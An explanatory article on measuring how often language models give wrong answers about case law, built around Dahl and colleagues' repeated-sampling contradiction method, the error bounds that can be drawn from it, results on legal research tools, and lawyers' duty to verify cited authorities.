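Looking up citations can also reveal errors when nobody knows where they came from. On 4 December 2026, in State v. Smith, the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer could not explain them and said that no generative AI had written that section, and the court did not determine their origin, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). Sampling requires asking a model the same question repeatedly, and a court reading a finished brief has neither the model nor the question.

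### Asking twice and looking for contradictions

Dahl and colleagues ran an early large test of how accurately language models answer questions about case law. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts (district courts, courts of appeals and the Supreme Court) and put more than 800,000 queries to four models. For nine of their 14 tasks, such as naming the judge who wrote an opinion, they could compare the answers with existing records. GPT-4 was wrong at least 58% of the time on these tasks, and Llama 2 88%.

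No such records exist for the other five tasks, which include stating a case's central holding. For these the researchers used 100 cases from each level and a method that needs no answer key:

1. The model answers a question about a case at a temperature of 1.
2. It answers the identical question again.
3. GPT-4 judges whether the two answers contradict each other.

Two of the researchers also judged 100 of the responses. Their agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 0.87 and 0.77, and their agreement with each other was 0.79.

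Most sampling methods assume that a consistent answer is more likely to be right. Dahl and colleagues did not want to assume this about legal questions, so they counted only contradictions. The table shows how often the two answers contradicted each other.

| Task | GPT-4, Supreme Court | GPT-4, courts of appeals | GPT-4, district courts | Other models, all courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual background | 46% | 75% | 71% | 67–95% |
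| Procedural posture (how the case reached the court) | 47% | 66% | 73% | 55–89% |
| Subsequent history | 8% | 45% | 48% | 22–81% |
| Core legal question | 57% | 81% | 76% | 72–96% |
| Central holding | 60% | 83% | 77% | 73–95% |

With 100 cases per cell, the margin of error is up to ten percentage points either way. The lowest figure, 8%, is the least informative because GPT-4 repeated the same mistake, so its answers did not contradict each other. It tended to answer that the litigation ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although the Court often sends cases back to a lower court for more proceedings.

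### What a contradiction rate proves

Dahl and colleagues present the contradiction rate as a lower bound on the error rate. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so the contradiction rate is a lower bound on the share of questions where at least one of the two answers is wrong. The share of individual answers that are wrong can be smaller than the contradiction rate, because one answer in each contradictory pair may be right.

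Suppose a model states the right holding 70% of the time and otherwise gives a different wrong one each time. If it is asked the same question twice, both answers will be right 49% of the time and they will contradict each other the other 51%, even though the error rate is only 30%.

It is still possible to get a valid bound for single answers. If e is the average error rate and the model draws its two answers independently, both are right in at least (1 − e)² of pairs. Those pairs can't contradict each other, so the contradiction rate c is at most 1 − (1 − e)². Rearranging gives

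e ≥ 1 − √(1 − c)

For GPT-4's statements of central holdings, the contradiction rates of 60%, 83% and 77% imply error rates of at least 37%, 59% and 52%. These minimums are lower than the published bounds but still far too high for legal work. They depend on GPT-4 having judged the contradictions correctly, and they apply to answers generated at a temperature of 1.

The true error rates could be much higher, because the method misses every error that a model repeats. On questions with two possible answers, the contradiction rate has the same ambiguity as agreement rates between models. A contradiction rate of 18% would fit either a model that is wrong 10% of the time on every question or one that is wrong 90% of the time.

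All four models are about three years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The method is still useful to a law firm that wants to test its own model. If the firm asks 400 typical questions twice and 20% of the pairs of answers contradict each other, at least 11% of the answers are wrong, or about 8% after allowing for sampling error. The firm then has reason to doubt a vendor that claims 95% accuracy on such questions. A low contradiction rate would not confirm the vendor's claim.

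### Whether agreement signals a right answer

Dahl and colleagues did not assume that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but they did test whether it does. On the tasks with known answers, they sampled ten extra answers and used the share that matched the model's main answer as its confidence. They then measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right half of the time, their gap is 0.3.

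| Model | Calibration error | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

The models were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate, but PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 were better calibrated. Rescaling the confidence scores reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it requires known answers, so the result is no longer label-free. Llama 2's rescaled scores matched its accuracy better, but they all fell between 0 and 0.3, too low for a lawyer to treat any answer as safe.

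A model with a low calibration error may not be useful. When PaLM 2 gave citations for cases from the courts of appeals, it was wrong essentially every time, yet its calibration error was 0.004. When accuracy is zero, the calibration error equals the average confidence, so an error this low means that the sampled citations almost never matched the main one. Llama 2 was also wrong every time when it was shown three worked examples and asked whether real Supreme Court cases existed, but its calibration error was 0.998 because it repeated the same denial in nearly every sample. A detector based on agreement between samples would have caught PaLM 2's errors but missed Llama 2's.

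Some wrong answers recur because a model is biased towards famous names. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, Llama 2 named Justice Story too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice McLean. Calibration was worse on questions like this, where a model can default to a well-known judge or court.

Some features of a case also help predict errors. Errors were more common for lower courts and for the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases, and three of the four models improved sharply on the Court's most prominent 10% of cases. The models did worst on cases from the D.C. Circuit, though lawyers usually regard it as the most influential federal appeals court. A firm could use these features to decide which answers to check first, without any sampling, but it would have to test them on its own model.

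### Contradictions between right answers

The bound on the error rate holds only if each question has one right answer. Legal questions often leave out something the answer depends on, so two samples can contradict each other without either being wrong.

| What the question leaves out | Two answers that could both be right | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals courts disagree | "The clause is enforceable" and "The clause is unenforceable" | The court |
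| States have different rules | "The time limit is two years" and "The time limit is three years" | The state |
| The law has changed | "The rule applies" and "The rule no longer applies" | The date |
| A court affirmed part of a judgment and reversed the rest | "The court affirmed" and "The court reversed" | The part of the judgment |

Suppose 10% of a firm's questions are about points on which appeals courts disagree, and the model picks each side half the time without naming a court. These questions would add five percentage points to the contradiction rate even if every answer were correct in some court. Dahl and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking about particular cases. They also left out partial reversals when they asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed. A law firm can't leave out its awkward cases, but it can name the court and date in every question, which also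 makes the answers more useful.

The added details have to be true. Dahl and colleagues asked models for the year in which the Supreme Court had overruled cases that it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82% and PaLM 2 every time. If the samples gave different years, a detector would flag the answer, but every sample would still imply that the case had been overruled. A citator, a database of how later courts have treated each case, shows directly whether it has been.

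The result also depends on how sampled answers are compared. In Riley v. California (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. One sample might contain that rule, and another the broader rule that police generally need a warrant to search a phone. The broader rule entails the narrower one, but the narrower does not entail the broader, so semantic entropy would count them as different meanings. A test for contradictions would not flag them, because both can be true. It would therefore give fewer false alarms, but it would also miss cases where a model states a holding too broadly, which is a serious mistake in a brief.

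Some questions have no single right answer, even when they include every detail. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, points out that when a question allows several legal approaches, some or all of a model's different answers may be viable. Comparing them with one lawyer's answer is of limited use, because lawyers would also disagree.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave models the facts and both sides' arguments for 500 hard disputes from real cases and asked which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named different parties when asked the identical question again, even at a temperature of 0, where the way a vendor runs a model can still introduce some variation.

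A lawyer who asked only once would not have seen this instability. It is a good reason to research both sides before advising a client, but it does not prove that either answer was wrong, since judges might also disagree about a hard case. Here an error score works better as a sign that the point is arguable than as an estimate of the chance of error.

Legal tasks with a fixed list of answers are easier to score because the wording of the answer can't vary. *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026) uses signals from inside the model to make legal classification more reliable.

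### Commercial research tools

Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents retrieved from a database. Dahl and colleagues expected such tools to solve, or at least mask, errors on questions that a legal database can answer, but other errors remain. According to the UNC Law Library, Magesh and colleagues' *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) found that these tools hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time.

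Those figures are high enough that even a reasonable detector would miss many errors. Suppose a firm asks 1,000 questions and its detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones.

| | Tool wrong 17% of the time | Tool wrong 33% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 285 | 365 |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 51 | 99 |
| Residual error rate | 7.1% | 15.6% |

Looking up the tool's citations would do little to reduce these rates if the citations are real and the errors lie in what the tool says about them. Dahl and colleagues describe how such errors could arise. The tool may retrieve a case that a later court has overruled, or one that doesn't bind the court hearing the client's case. If the retrieved cases conflict, the model has to choose between them.

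Retrieval also lets a program check whether the passage cited for each claim supports it, much as a checker can compare a medical summary with the patient's record. This can catch a misstated holding that the model would repeat in every sample. But a passage can support a claim and still be the wrong authority, for example if it comes from a dissenting judge, so the program would also need to check who wrote it.

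A firm may be unable to use most other detectors with a commercial tool, because the vendor may provide only text and fix the temperature. It can still ask the same question twice and compare the answers. If the tool retrieves different cases each time, the answers may differ because of the search rather than the model. Such a difference still suggests that one of the searches missed something relevant.

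### The duty to verify

Lawyers must check the authorities they cite, whether or not a detector has flagged them. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on research that someone else did with AI, have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources. These include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The court compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work.

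The court also warned of penalties for misusing AI, which range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and a referral to the police, according to Bot Mutiny. In State v. Smith, the Nebraska court removed the fictitious citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It repeated that the duty to verify applies with or without AI. A 2026 amendment to one American state's court rules, cited by the UNC Law Library, requires filings to include a verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

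A low error score would not satisfy any of these duties. It would also save little work on citations, because the lawyer has to open each case anyway. The scores could help the lawyer prioritize, by showing which statements of law to read most closely and where to search for contrary authority. A lawyer who skips the unflagged cases is relying on the detector to have caught every error, but it will miss errors that the model makes consistently.

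Dahl and colleagues argue that people who represent themselves stand to gain most from language models but also face the greatest risk, because they often have cases in lower courts and may not know when to doubt an answer. With an error score, they would know that something might be wrong but not how to check it. A tool that looked up every citation before displaying it, and linked to the judgment, would protect them from invented cases without requiring them to interpret a score. They would still need help to tell whether a real case supports their argument.
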